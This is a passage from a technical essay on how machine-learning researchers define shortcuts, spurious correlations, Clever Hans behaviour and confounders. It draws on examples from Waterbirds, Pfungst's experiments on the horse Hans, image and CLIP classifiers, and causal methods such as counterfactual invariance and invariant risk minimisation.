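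One could try to fix the definition by taking the core feature to be the network's possibly wrong estimate of the bird's type from its appearance, instead of the true type. Suppose that this estimate is right 90% of the time in every group. Among the Waterbirds training images where the estimate is "landbird", about 39% of those with a water background would actually show waterbirds, compared with 0.2% of those with a land background. The background would add a great deal of information in training but none in the balanced test set, so both conditions would hold.

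This fix works only if the core feature is hard to read, which was not the case in an example from Puli and colleagues. They trained a linear model on 1,000 artificial examples, each with 300 input numbers. One number, the core feature, always equalled the label, which was 1 or −1. Another, the cue, was ten times as large and had the same sign as the label about 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly but got fewer than 40% right on a test set where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had relied heavily on the cue even though the core feature was easy to read and predicted the label perfectly. Most people would call this shortcut learning, but the conditional-information definition excludes it.

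Li and colleagues instead require the core feature to determine the label, so no other feature can add information about the label. If both papers use the same core feature, then nothing can be spurious under Tanaka and colleagues' definition. That definition is better suited to tasks in which the intended evidence is incomplete, such as classifying skin lesions, where D'Amour and colleagues describe a network that relied on surgical ink. Li and colleagues' definition suits tasks like Waterbirds.

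### A cue that never fails in training

Lee and colleagues describe a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier based on the animal and one based on the background would both score perfectly on the training data and on an i.i.d. test set.

As the previous section explained, Ye and colleagues' 2024 definition of a spurious correlation excludes cues like this, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* includes them. The location of the stars and moons is another such cue. Under the definition Geirhos and colleagues use, nobody can call the rule based on location a shortcut until someone has produced shifted data.

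The shortcut bias has a more technical problem, which is that it can only be computed from conflicting pairs. In the Waterbirds training set, the 240 exceptions to the background rule are enough to form about 703,000 pairs of the same type of bird on different backgrounds and 390,000 pairs of different types on the same background. Without these exceptions there would be no conflicting pairs to average over, so S_α and S_β would be undefined.

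One new picture is enough to fix this. A cow on sand forms a conflicting pair with every cow on grass, and another with every camel on sand. If a network that fits the training data calls the new animal a camel, its shortcut bias on these pairs is 1, and if it calls the animal a cow, the bias is 0. Lee and colleagues use the same fact in practice. They train several classifiers that all fit the training data but disagree on other images, then use a few labels to choose which one to keep. In their experiments, one label could be enough if it was for an image on which the classifiers disagreed.

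Tanaka and colleagues' definition gives the same result as before. If the animal can always be recognised, the background adds no information, so it is not spurious. Likewise, the animal adds no information once the background is known. The two features are interchangeable in the training data, and only the deployment data can distinguish them.

### Cues that work only in combination

In the star-and-moon pictures, the stars are on one diagonal and the moons on the other. If every corner is equally common, half of the stars and half of the moons are on the left, so horizontal position isn't correlated with shape. Neither is vertical position. But the two positions together always identify the shape.

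The function c in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* compares one feature with one target. It is zero for both side and height, which suggests that there is no spurious correlation to exploit, yet the network in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment learned to use the two in combination. The survey's definition can cover this case, since F may include higher-level attributes such as "on the diagonal from top right to bottom left", but someone has to think of the attribute first. Twenty yes-or-no cues form 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so checking every combination quickly becomes impractical.

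The shortcut bias has a similar limitation. On a test set in which each shape appears equally often in every corner, a network that follows location has a bias of 1 if α is the diagonal, but only 0.5, the same as a network that answers at random, if α is only the side. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the whole rule, so they don't need to list the features it uses.

The same issue arises with text. Researchers have often tried to remove spurious correlations by balancing how often each word occurs with each label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a model that can exploit single words can also exploit some interactions between them, and that these interactions should count as spurious too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also argues that discarding training examples until a spurious feature is independent of the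 label might not work.

But a combination of words can also carry the meaning that a model is supposed to learn. If a dataset has equal numbers of reviews that contain "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", then "not" and "good" are each equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews. Only the combination shows which reviews are favourable, so it is the core feature. These reviews have the same statistical structure as the star-and-moon pictures, so no calculation on the training data alone could show that one combination is spurious and the other is not. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* accordingly warns that too much balancing throws away meaningful signal.

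A model can also go wrong by using too few of the relevant features. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is legitimate evidence for an elephant, but the networks are wrong to ignore shape. If F_relevant contains both features, a network that uses only texture relies on no spurious correlation. The survey's definition therefore doesn't count this as a shortcut, while Geirhos and colleagues' definition does, because the network's rule fails on unusual pictures. In this case, their test-based definition seems closer to what people mean by "shortcut".

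### The same data with a different task

If the task is to sort the Waterbirds pictures by habitat instead, the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still works. The background moves into F_relevant, and the bird's characteristics move out.

The test-based definition also reverses its result. A rule that predicts the habitat from the type of bird would be 95% accurate in training and 50% accurate on the balanced test set, exactly as the background rule was in the original task, so the bird is now the shortcut. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the background becomes the core feature and the bird becomes α. The shortcut bias falls from 1 to 0 for the model that follows the background and rises from 0 to 1 for the model that follows the bird.

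Tanaka and colleagues' definition gives a less satisfying result. The background now determines the label, so the bird adds no information and does not count as spurious, for the same reason that the background did not count as spurious before.

Every definition depends on the model's purpose at some point: Geirhos and colleagues' in the choice of shifted tests, the survey's in F_relevant, Tanaka and colleagues' in the deployment distribution, and Li and colleagues' in the label itself. The choice of definition therefore affects how people could settle a disagreement about a particular model. A dispute over F_relevant is about what the task means, so an expert might resolve it without new data. If people disagree about the deployment distribution, someone may have to find out which patients or pictures the model will be used on.

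### Does every error reveal a shortcut?

Li and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a core feature is never a shortcut relative to another feature, whatever the model does. They also prove (Theorem 5) that if a task has a core feature and the model's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, then some feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature. They take this to suggest that existing models are almost inevitably at risk of shortcut learning.

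The proof uses the model's own output as the shortcut feature. For example, a network that classifies 99% of the Waterbirds images correctly has an output with two possible values, so the output qualifies as a feature. S is −1 for two birds of the same type with different outputs, and 1 for two birds of different types with the same output. (The printed proof has 0 for the second case, but the theorem holds either way.) The shortcut bias is therefore 1, the highest possible value, and it would also be 1 for a network with an accuracy of 60%.

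The definition is even wider than the theorem suggests, because it counts the background as a shortcut for a model that answers "landbird" whatever the image. For two birds of the same type on different backgrounds, both the outputs and the labels agree, so S_α is 0. For two birds of different types on the same background, the outputs agree but the labels differ, so S_β is 1. The resulting bias is 0.5.

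The same happens with features other than the background. When β is the core feature, S_α is at most zero and S_β is at least zero. If all four groups are present, both are exactly zero only for a model that is always right or always wrong. For any other model, every two-valued feature that occurs with both values in both classes is a shortcut relative to the core feature. Even whether the top-left pixel's value is odd or even would count. The imperfect shape rule from the Waterbirds example, which is right 90% of the time in every group, has a shortcut bias of 0.18 with respect to the background, though it never uses the background. This is the probability that exactly one of two images is misclassified, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1.

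Treating a model's output as evidence of what it has learned has some merit, because networks can learn rules that nobody would have listed in advance. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the label a network prefers to learn can differ from the label that a shortcut feature alone would give. The researchers inspected the networks' predictions and gave each group a "shortcut label", which was the label the network predicted for most of the group's members. This label could depend on both shortcut and core features.

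That procedure produces a short rule, with one label per group, which others can check on new images. The output of a single model is much less informative because it reproduces all of the model's errors, whatever their cause, including those on birds that were half hidden or badly lit. Theorem 5 is correct, but it shows little more than that a model with errors doesn't follow the core feature perfectly. It is weak evidence that shortcut learning is almost inevitable, because it would also hold for a model whose errors were unrelated to any cue and whose accuracy was the same for every mix of backgrounds.

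Li and colleagues say informally that a shortcut should be easy to learn as well as misleading, and after Theorem 5 they limit themselves to shortcuts that typically emerge early in training. Their formal definition is broader because it has no condition about ease of learning. Adding one would help, and so would a requirement to name the feature before looking at the model's errors.

The measure also needs a baseline. For pairs of birds of the same type, one could compare how often the outputs differ when the backgrounds differ and when they match. For the shape rule, both figures are 18%, so the background makes no difference. For the model that always answers "landbird", both are zero. For the background rule, they are 100% and 0%. A gap like that would be much better evidence of a shortcut than a positive shortcut bias, though landbirds on water could still be harder to recognise for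 some other reason.

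## Clever Hans behaviour: when a passed test does not show the ability

Clever Hans behaviour is success on a test by using a cue rather than the ability the test was meant to measure. A shortcut is a way of reaching answers, and a model can have one whether or not anybody tests it. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, usually without causing confusion, but in some cases only one of them applies.

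### The horse that passed

By 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, had spent about four years teaching a horse named Hans, using wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping with his right forefoot. When someone asked him for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also seemed to read German, know the calendar and recognise musical notes.

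Many people suspected a trick, but von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and a physiologist, signed a statement that they had found no tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signals "of the kind which are at present familiar". Much of the public concluded that Hans could think, though the signers had not claimed this.

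The psychologist Carl Stumpf, one of the thirteen, then began a more careful investigation with two colleagues. One of them, Oskar Pfungst, ran the experiments in October and November 1904 and published the results in German in 1907. The English translation, *Clever Hans*, appeared in 1911.

### What Pfungst varied

Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They then repeated each sum with both numbers known. In later tests Hans wore large blinders, and the questioner stood either out of Hans's sight or a step further forward, where Hans could see him.

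| Task | What varied | Correct if yes | Correct if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap the numeral on a card | Did the questioner know the answer? | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word in a row of placards | Did the questioner know the answer? | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | Did the questioner know the answer? | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tap a number while wearing blinders | Could Hans see the questioner? | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

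Hans wore the blinders in both conditions of the last test, so discomfort cannot explain his failures.

Some of the smaller tests are equally convincing evidence that Hans relied on people who knew the answer. Hans spelled words by tapping the row and column of each letter in a table. Pfungst, who knew the positions of only "a" and "s", asked him to spell three words. Hans got those two letters right and every other letter wrong. In another test, Hans named the correct day of the week for 4 of 14 dates. His keeper, who was standing nearby, had known the answers to those four.

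An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily a weak control can mislead. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of these correctly. In the 25 tests where he certainly had not seen the questioner, he was right only 24% of the time. Anyone who counted the doubtful tests as "unseen", as von Osten did, would have found Hans right in about half of the "unseen" tests and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

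### What the horse was responding to

After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst found that the questioner could turn his back on Hans and still get the right answer, although *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the cue as a facial expression.

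Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. If he bent forward without asking anything, Hans started tapping. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst reports similar results in 26 such tests. The blinders had shown only that Hans needed to see something. These tests identified it as the questioner's movement, because Hans followed the movement even when it led him to a wrong answer.

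The cue also explains why Hans could answer strangers. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's role, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually less than a millimetre, and none figured out what he was watching for.

Pfungst believed that von Osten had taught Hans the cue by accident. During the lessons, the pins, the balls and the spoken numbers kept changing, but von Osten always straightened up when stopping would earn Hans a carrot. Nobody recorded the lessons, so this account is a reconstruction, but it fits the results. Lessons like these resemble ordinary training in machine learning, which also rewards only the answer, however the model reaches it.

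Hans did have an unusual ability to detect movements that most people missed. His failures without the cue do not rule out that a horse could learn to count, because his training had rewarded him for watching people. Pfungst doubted that another training method would have worked, but he concluded only that nobody had yet demonstrated conceptual thought in animals.

### A horse classifier that used a tag

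*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in a classifier that recognised pictures of horses. The study compared a deep neural network with an older type of model that used Fisher vectors, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models did very well on the test set. Heatmaps showed that the network relied mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model relied mostly on the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed before.

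The researchers then tested the models roughly as Pfungst had tested the horse. Cutting out the tag, the equivalent of putting blinders on Hans, greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's confidence that the picture showed a horse, but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse", just as Pfungst could make Hans tap 20 instead of 13.

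The tag cannot account for the model's whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures did not have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, using an algorithm called SpRAy, and found that the model sometimes relied on the horse and rider, and sometimes on hurdles and other riding equipment. The neural network was also flawed, because it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. "Clever Hans" therefore often describes some of a model's successes better than it describes the whole model.

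### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start with a large model that someone else trained without labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developers train a small classifier on these numbers for their own task. If the representation depends heavily on an irrelevant cue, every classifier built on it may depend on that cue too.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in several widely used models. CLIP learned by matching images with their captions, and SimCLR and BarlowTwins by matching two altered versions of the same image. The researchers also tested D2Neighbors and PatchCore, which find defects in factory products by comparing each new image with images of good products. For the truck and fish tasks, they used an ordinary network trained with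 labels as a comparison.

| Model | Task | Cue | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8 kinds of truck | Logos and other text | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Trained with labels | 8 kinds of truck | Logos and other text | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CLIP | 16 kinds of fish | People in the picture | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 16 kinds of fish | People in the picture | 82.2% | 78.6% |
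| BarlowTwins | 16 kinds of fish | People in the picture | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 16 kinds of fish | People in the picture | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| D2Neighbors | Product defects | Very fine image detail | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| PatchCore | Product defects | Very fine image detail | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores for defects are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses defects or raises false alarms.

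In the truck and fish tests, the researchers left the cue in the pictures but made it useless. They put a logo on every truck picture, and for the fish they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. For the factory pictures, they switched to a different method of shrinking images, which smoothed away the finest detail. The picture quality improved, but D2Neighbors went from missing 4% of the defects to missing 26%.

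The comparison network's accuracy on fish also fell, by 2.0 points, so pictures with people may be somewhat harder. CLIP's loss of 2.7 points on fish is therefore weak evidence that it relied on the people in the pictures, but BarlowTwins' loss of 7.5 points is much stronger evidence. On trucks, CLIP lost 4.5 points and the comparison network only 0.6. When the researchers disabled the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%, which is good evidence that text had caused the loss.

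Kauffmann and colleagues also used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined an older collection, in which no one had COVID-19, with a newer one that included patients with and without it. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% on the whole test set but only 75.2% on the scans from the newer collection. It wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the newer collection's healthy scans, compared with 14% of healthy scans overall. The 40% figure is imprecise because the test set had only 25 healthy scans from the newer collection, but even half that rate would be a serious problem in a diagnostic tool. Further analysis showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both had writing on them.

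The paper claims to be the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. That is too strong for defect detection, because *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every model it examined sometimes flagged the right pictures for the wrong reasons.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the way the models learn than to their data. Text in a picture often helps to match the picture with its caption, so it was a valid cue during CLIP's training. The same text became a spurious feature when CLIP was used to sort trucks. A model can therefore pass a test on one task by using a cue that it legitimately learned on another.

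### Is Clever Hans behaviour just another name for a shortcut?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* equates Clever Hans behaviour with a shortcut as the survey defines it. This fits the example of the tag on the horse pictures, because the model relied on an irrelevant feature and also passed the test. But the survey's definition does not require the model to have taken a test or passed one.

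One argument for keeping the terms apart is that Hans got his cue from the questioner, whose head moved at the right moment because he knew the answer. Hans could therefore be right about anything the questioner knew. Pfungst remarks that von Osten could have discovered this by asking for the logarithm of 1,000, which he had never taught Hans. Harder questions would not have made Hans fail. New questioners didn't either, because most people made the same movement. A source tag is a much less reliable cue because it helps only where it happens to appear with horses. Surgical ink on a skin lesion is a closer parallel, since it too comes from someone who has already judged the case.

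This argument is weaker than it looks because developers are examiners too. When they take the training and test data from the same pool, they supply the cue in both. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that the cue can also be in the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. So we can't distinguish Hans from an image classifier by whether the examiner supplied the cue. The requirement that the learner pass a test is a better way to distinguish the terms.

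#### A shortcut that fails the test

A classifier that identified horses only by the source tag would miss about four-fifths of the horse pictures and fail an ordinary test. It would still be using a shortcut under the survey's definition, but this would not be Clever Hans behaviour, because nobody would think the classifier could recognise horses. Geirhos and colleagues would not call it a shortcut, because they require a shortcut to work on ordinary test data. Their definition is therefore closer to the idea of Clever Hans than the survey's is.

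The same rule can also pass one test and fail another. The background rule in Waterbirds, for example, would do well on a random test set but no better than guessing on the balanced one. The rule is a shortcut in both cases, but using it would be Clever Hans behaviour only on the random test. Improving a test can therefore end Clever Hans behaviour without changing what the learner relies on. Hans failed when he wore the large blinders, but he kept straining to see the questioner.

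#### A model that has already seen the answers

If the test questions and their answers were in a model's training data, a common worry with language models, the model could get a high score by recalling the answers without being able to solve new problems. In the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, this is overfitting and not a shortcut, because recall would fail on new questions from the same source. The survey's definition does not fit well either. The exact wording of each question could be called an irrelevant feature, but if each wording occurs only once, there is no general pattern for the model to exploit.

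Whether answering from memory counts as Clever Hans behaviour depends on how broadly one understands "cue". The wording of a question prompts the stored answer, and the high score is no evidence of the ability being tested, so the term fits in a broad sense. In 1904, however, memorisation was a rival explanation for Hans's answers. Zell and Freund argued that he had an extraordinary memory and had learned them by heart. Pfungst's results count against this, because a horse that had memorised the answers would not have needed a questioner who knew them.

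The two explanations also call for different tests. New questions would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but Hans would have passed them as long as he could see someone who knew the answer. Hiding the questioner exposed Hans but would make no difference to a model that had memorised the test. Calling both "Clever Hans" is reasonable as a warning about the score, but anyone checking a particular model has to say which one they suspect.

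## Confounder: what causal analysis adds and where it stops

In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Many machine-learning papers use the word loosely to mean the cue that a model wrongly relies on. Causal analysis can explain where such cues come from and why a correction that works on one dataset does harm on another. It has been less successful at guiding which features a model should use.

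### Three small causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Three variables are enough to show how most spurious correlations arise:

| Graph | Example | Are the outer variables correlated? | Are they correlated among cases with the same middle variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Token position ← hospital → pneumonia | Yes | No |
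| Chain | Skin cancer → look of the lesion → surgical ink | Yes | No |
| Common effect | Genre → film is in the dataset ← quality | No | Yes |

The hospital is a confounder because it affects both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia. In the chain, if doctors decide which lesions to mark with ink only by how they look, the ink gives no further information about cancer among lesions that look the same.

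Two variables can also become correlated when data are selected by a common effect of both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a collection that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 horror films and half of 100 romantic comedies are good. If every romantic comedy gets at least 100 reviews but only the good horror films do, the collection contains 50 horror films, all good, and 100 romantic comedies, half of them good. Genre now predicts quality, although it did not before the selection and the two have no common cause.

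Herbert Simon found that a common cause and a causal chain produce the same pattern in the data, so the analyst needs to know from another source which variables cause which.

### Two meanings of "confounder"

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses waterbirds to show how the meanings differ. A bird's characteristics (its appearance and abilities) influence where it lives and also make it a waterbird or a landbird, so they are the confounder in the causal sense. In looser usage, the confounder would be the background. Someone who followed the advice to "remove the confounder" in the causal sense would therefore remove the bird's characteristics and leave the background.

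The survey recommends using "confounder" only for a common cause, and "shortcut" where "confounder" is now used loosely. The background is a property of the picture, so "spurious feature" describes it more exactly than "shortcut", which means a rule that a model has learned.

The survey's graph describes birds in nature. In the artificial Waterbirds dataset, the arrow runs directly from the label to the background.

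### An unreliable cue without a confounder

Some cues are unreliable even without a confounder. The survey describes a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. A model could predict B from C until something other than B determines C. (The survey says this prediction becomes unreliable when someone intervenes on B, but C would still follow B. The link breaks when someone intervenes on C.) Surgical ink is a cue like this. At a clinic where nobody marks lesions, the ink is absent whether or not the patient has cancer. Searching for a common cause of ink and cancer would not have revealed the problem.

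A model could also predict C from A, which causes C. For example, heavy rain predicts flooded fields because it makes a river overflow. If engineers build a wall around the fields, rain no longer predicts flooding there. A causal correlation can therefore be as fragile as any other.

### Defining unwanted cues by the paths that change

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define unwanted cues by comparing two causal graphs, one for the training data and one for the settings where people will use the model. Their definition uses *open paths*, which are series of arrows, pointing in either direction, along which a correlation can pass. Holding fixed a common cause or the middle variable of a chain closes the path. A common effect keeps the path closed unless someone holds fixed that effect or one of its consequences.

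Their example is a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals, each with its own watermark. They distinguish three types of feature:

- *Non-shortcut features* are connected to the disease only by open paths that exist in both settings. Cloudiness of the lungs is one, because the infection causes it everywhere.
- *Shortcut features* have at least one open path that is not the same in both settings. The watermark is one, because a new hospital has a different watermark or none.
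- *Irrelevant features*, such as the number of ribs, have no open path to the disease in the training data.

With enough data, a network will learn by itself to ignore the ribs, but it cannot learn from the training data to treat the watermark differently from the cloudy lungs, because both predict the disease in that data. Bellamy and colleagues conclude that experts have to identify such features and remove them before training, for example by cropping out the watermarks. This is harder for the traces that different manufacturers' scanners leave in an image, because people cannot see them.

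Confounding, in which the disease and the feature have a common cause, is only one source of shortcut features. The path that changes may also run from the disease to the feature or from the feature to the disease. The definition also handles two cases that the statistical meaning of "spurious" does not. Surgical ink is a shortcut feature for patients whom no doctor has examined, but the brightness of the night is not one for forecasting tides on an unlit beach.

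Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is informal, because they do not define exactly when a path stays the same. This matters even for cloudy lungs, because other infections also cause cloudiness. If those infections are common at hospitals with many COVID-19 patients, a second path connects cloudiness to COVID-19 through the hospital. That path will differ elsewhere, so the definition, read literally, would make cloudiness a shortcut feature, along with most other medical signs. A usable definition would have to measure how much of a feature's predictive value comes from the paths that change.

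### Counterfactual invariance

A common way to look for a spurious feature is to change it and see whether the model's output changes too. Veitch and colleagues turned this test into a definition. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, apart from cases of probability zero,

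f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody can observe both a real input and its counterfactual version. But Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually invariant model must also produce a particular statistical pattern in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

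Predicting whether readers will vote a product review "helpful" is prediction from causes, because the text influences the votes. If Z is the review's sentiment, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the predicted votes. Predicting a film reviewer's star rating from the text is prediction from effects, or *anti-causal* prediction, because the reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the text. If Z is the film's genre, replacing comedy actor Adam Sandler's name with Hugh Grant's should not change the predicted rating.

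| Causal graph | What must hold for a counterfactually invariant model |
|---|---|
| The label affects the input | The output is independent of Z among examples with the same label |
| The input affects the label, and Z and the label have a common cause | The output is independent of Z over all examples |
| The input affects the label, and selection links Z to the label | The output is independent of Z among examples with the same label |

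The last row needs the extra assumption that, without the selection, the part of the input that Z does not affect would be enough to predict the label.

The difference arises because an invariant model can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect. In the film example, the rating influences this part of the text. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than horror fans, even a perfect model will predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average. Its output should be unrelated to genre only among reviews with the same rating.

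In the product example, the votes are a common effect of the usable text and of factors that influence sentiment, such as the type of product. The usable text and the sentiment are unrelated overall, but they become correlated among reviews with the same votes, just as genre and quality became correlated among films with at least 100 reviews.

#### What the wrong condition does

In the Waterbirds dataset, imposing the wrong independence condition can make a model much less accurate. The type of bird affects the picture, so the right condition is that the model's answer is independent of the background among images with the same label. A perfect classifier meets this condition because it answers "waterbird" for every waterbird on either background. It does not meet the condition of independence over all images, because it answers "waterbird" for 85% of the training images with water and 1.6%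 of those with land. A model that had to answer "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds could classify at most 78% of the training images correctly, and to reach that figure it would have to misclassify all but about 20 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Half of all reviews are detailed, and half of each group, detailed or not, are about books. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. A model that predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews ignores sentiment, as it should. But among the helpful reviews, all the negative ones are detailed and only half of the positive ones are. Requiring predictions to be independent of sentiment among reviews with the same label would therefore penalise a model that is already invariant.

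Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one experiment, they planted a cue in clothing reviews by altering common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews. The text depends on the rating, so the same-label penalty was the right one. With that penalty, switching the cue changed the model's answer in 1.4% of cases, compared with 2.8% at best with the overall penalty.

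They also swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, from which the model predicted whether a product belonged to the clothing category. Here too, the model was predicting a cause from its effects, and the overall penalty made it more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty. In a third task, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "not" are a well-known spurious cue for contradiction. The same-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy, whereas the overall penalty brought no improvement.

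These results are good evidence that one has to know the direction of causation before choosing a correction. They are weaker evidence that the correction produces counterfactual invariance, because a model can meet the right condition without being invariant. The method also needs a record of Z for the training examples. *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) likewise relies on extra labels that are typically available during training.

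Invariance can also be too strict. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review. Sentiment then affects length, so a model invariant to sentiment cannot use length, even if readers find longer reviews more helpful on every website.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, but nobody has to name the spurious feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) reason in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that a correlation whose strength varies between environments is probably spurious. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Developers usually shuffle all their data together, which destroys this information.

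They illustrate the idea with three variables. X₁ is random with variance s, Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y from its cause, X₁, and its effect, X₂. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20.

ERM on the pooled data gives approximately 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂, with a mean squared error of about 0.92 in one environment and 0.96 in the other. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives errors of 10 and 20. But the best weight for X₁ alone is always 1, while the best weights for the two features together depend on s. If someone sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, the ERM prediction will be wrong by about 940,000, but the prediction from X₁ alone will be as accurate as before.

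IRM looks for a representation Φ, a way of transforming the input, on which the same final predictor w is the best one in every environment. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(· ∘ Φ) in every environment e

This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a simpler version called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

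Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. If multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative is not zero and a penalty applies. The constant λ scales the penalty.

For a rule aX₁ + bX₂ in the example, the penalty in an environment is zero only if

s[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² = 0

This equation can hold for both s = 10 and s = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The rule with a = 0 always predicts zero and has twice the error of the rule with a = 1, so a very large λ leads to the rule that uses X₁ alone. With a single environment, the equation has many more solutions, including the ordinary ERM rule.

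#### When IRM fails

The example works because the two environments differ in a way that changes the best rule based on all the features. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this doesn't happen. The training environments differ only in the average value of one cause of the target, so the best rule based on all the features is the same in both. IRM therefore rejects no features and gives the same model as ERM. That model fails in a new environment where an effect of the target has shifted.

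Collecting more environments helps, but a model may need a great many of them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that in the linear case, the best solution to the IRM objective fails to recover the right predictor more often than it succeeds. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), their condition for success is that there are more environments than spurious features. A photograph can have hundreds of spurious features, and few developers have that many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that two environments would often be enough, as two had been in their own experiments.

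Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear models, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail catastrophically unless the test data are sufficiently similar to the training data. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) also works on similar data, so they conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM in this setting.

Small samples cause a separate problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that a rule invariant in the full population may not look invariant in a sample. In the experiments of *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, the penalty came close to zero even with enough environments, although the model had not found an invariant rule.

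### The case for using only causes

IRM is one application of a more general argument. Suppose a model uses all the direct causes of its target and nothing else, and these causes produce the target in the same way everywhere. Then changes in other features cannot mislead the model, however large they are. Under these assumptions, using only the causes gives the lowest possible worst-case error over all changes to the features.

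This argument cannot apply literally to photographs, because no pixel causes a bird to be a waterbird. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the causal relationships are between the things the camera records, and that a model has to recover those things first. The argument fits tables of data more easily, since each column is already a variable such as age or income.

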